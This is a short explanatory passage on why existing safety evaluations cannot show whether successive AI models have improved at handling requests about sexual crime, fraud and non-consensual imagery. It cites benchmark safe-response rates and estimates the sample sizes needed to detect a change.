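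The study can't show whether models have improved on sexual crime. It includes GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, but each category has about 14 prompts, so one changed response moves a model's score by about 7 points. *A Safety Report* (2026), from researchers at Fudan University and other institutions, gives average safe rates on standard benchmarks of 91.59% for GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it compares different developers' models rather than successive releases. Appen's study tested four models against their successors using 334 prompts about illegal activity, but that category is too broad to separate fraud from violent crime.

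No independent study appears to have tracked successive models on fraud, sexual exploitation of adults or non-consensual imagery as Transluce did on mental health. A tester using separate samples would need about 900 prompts per model in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the safe-response rate from 93% to 96%.
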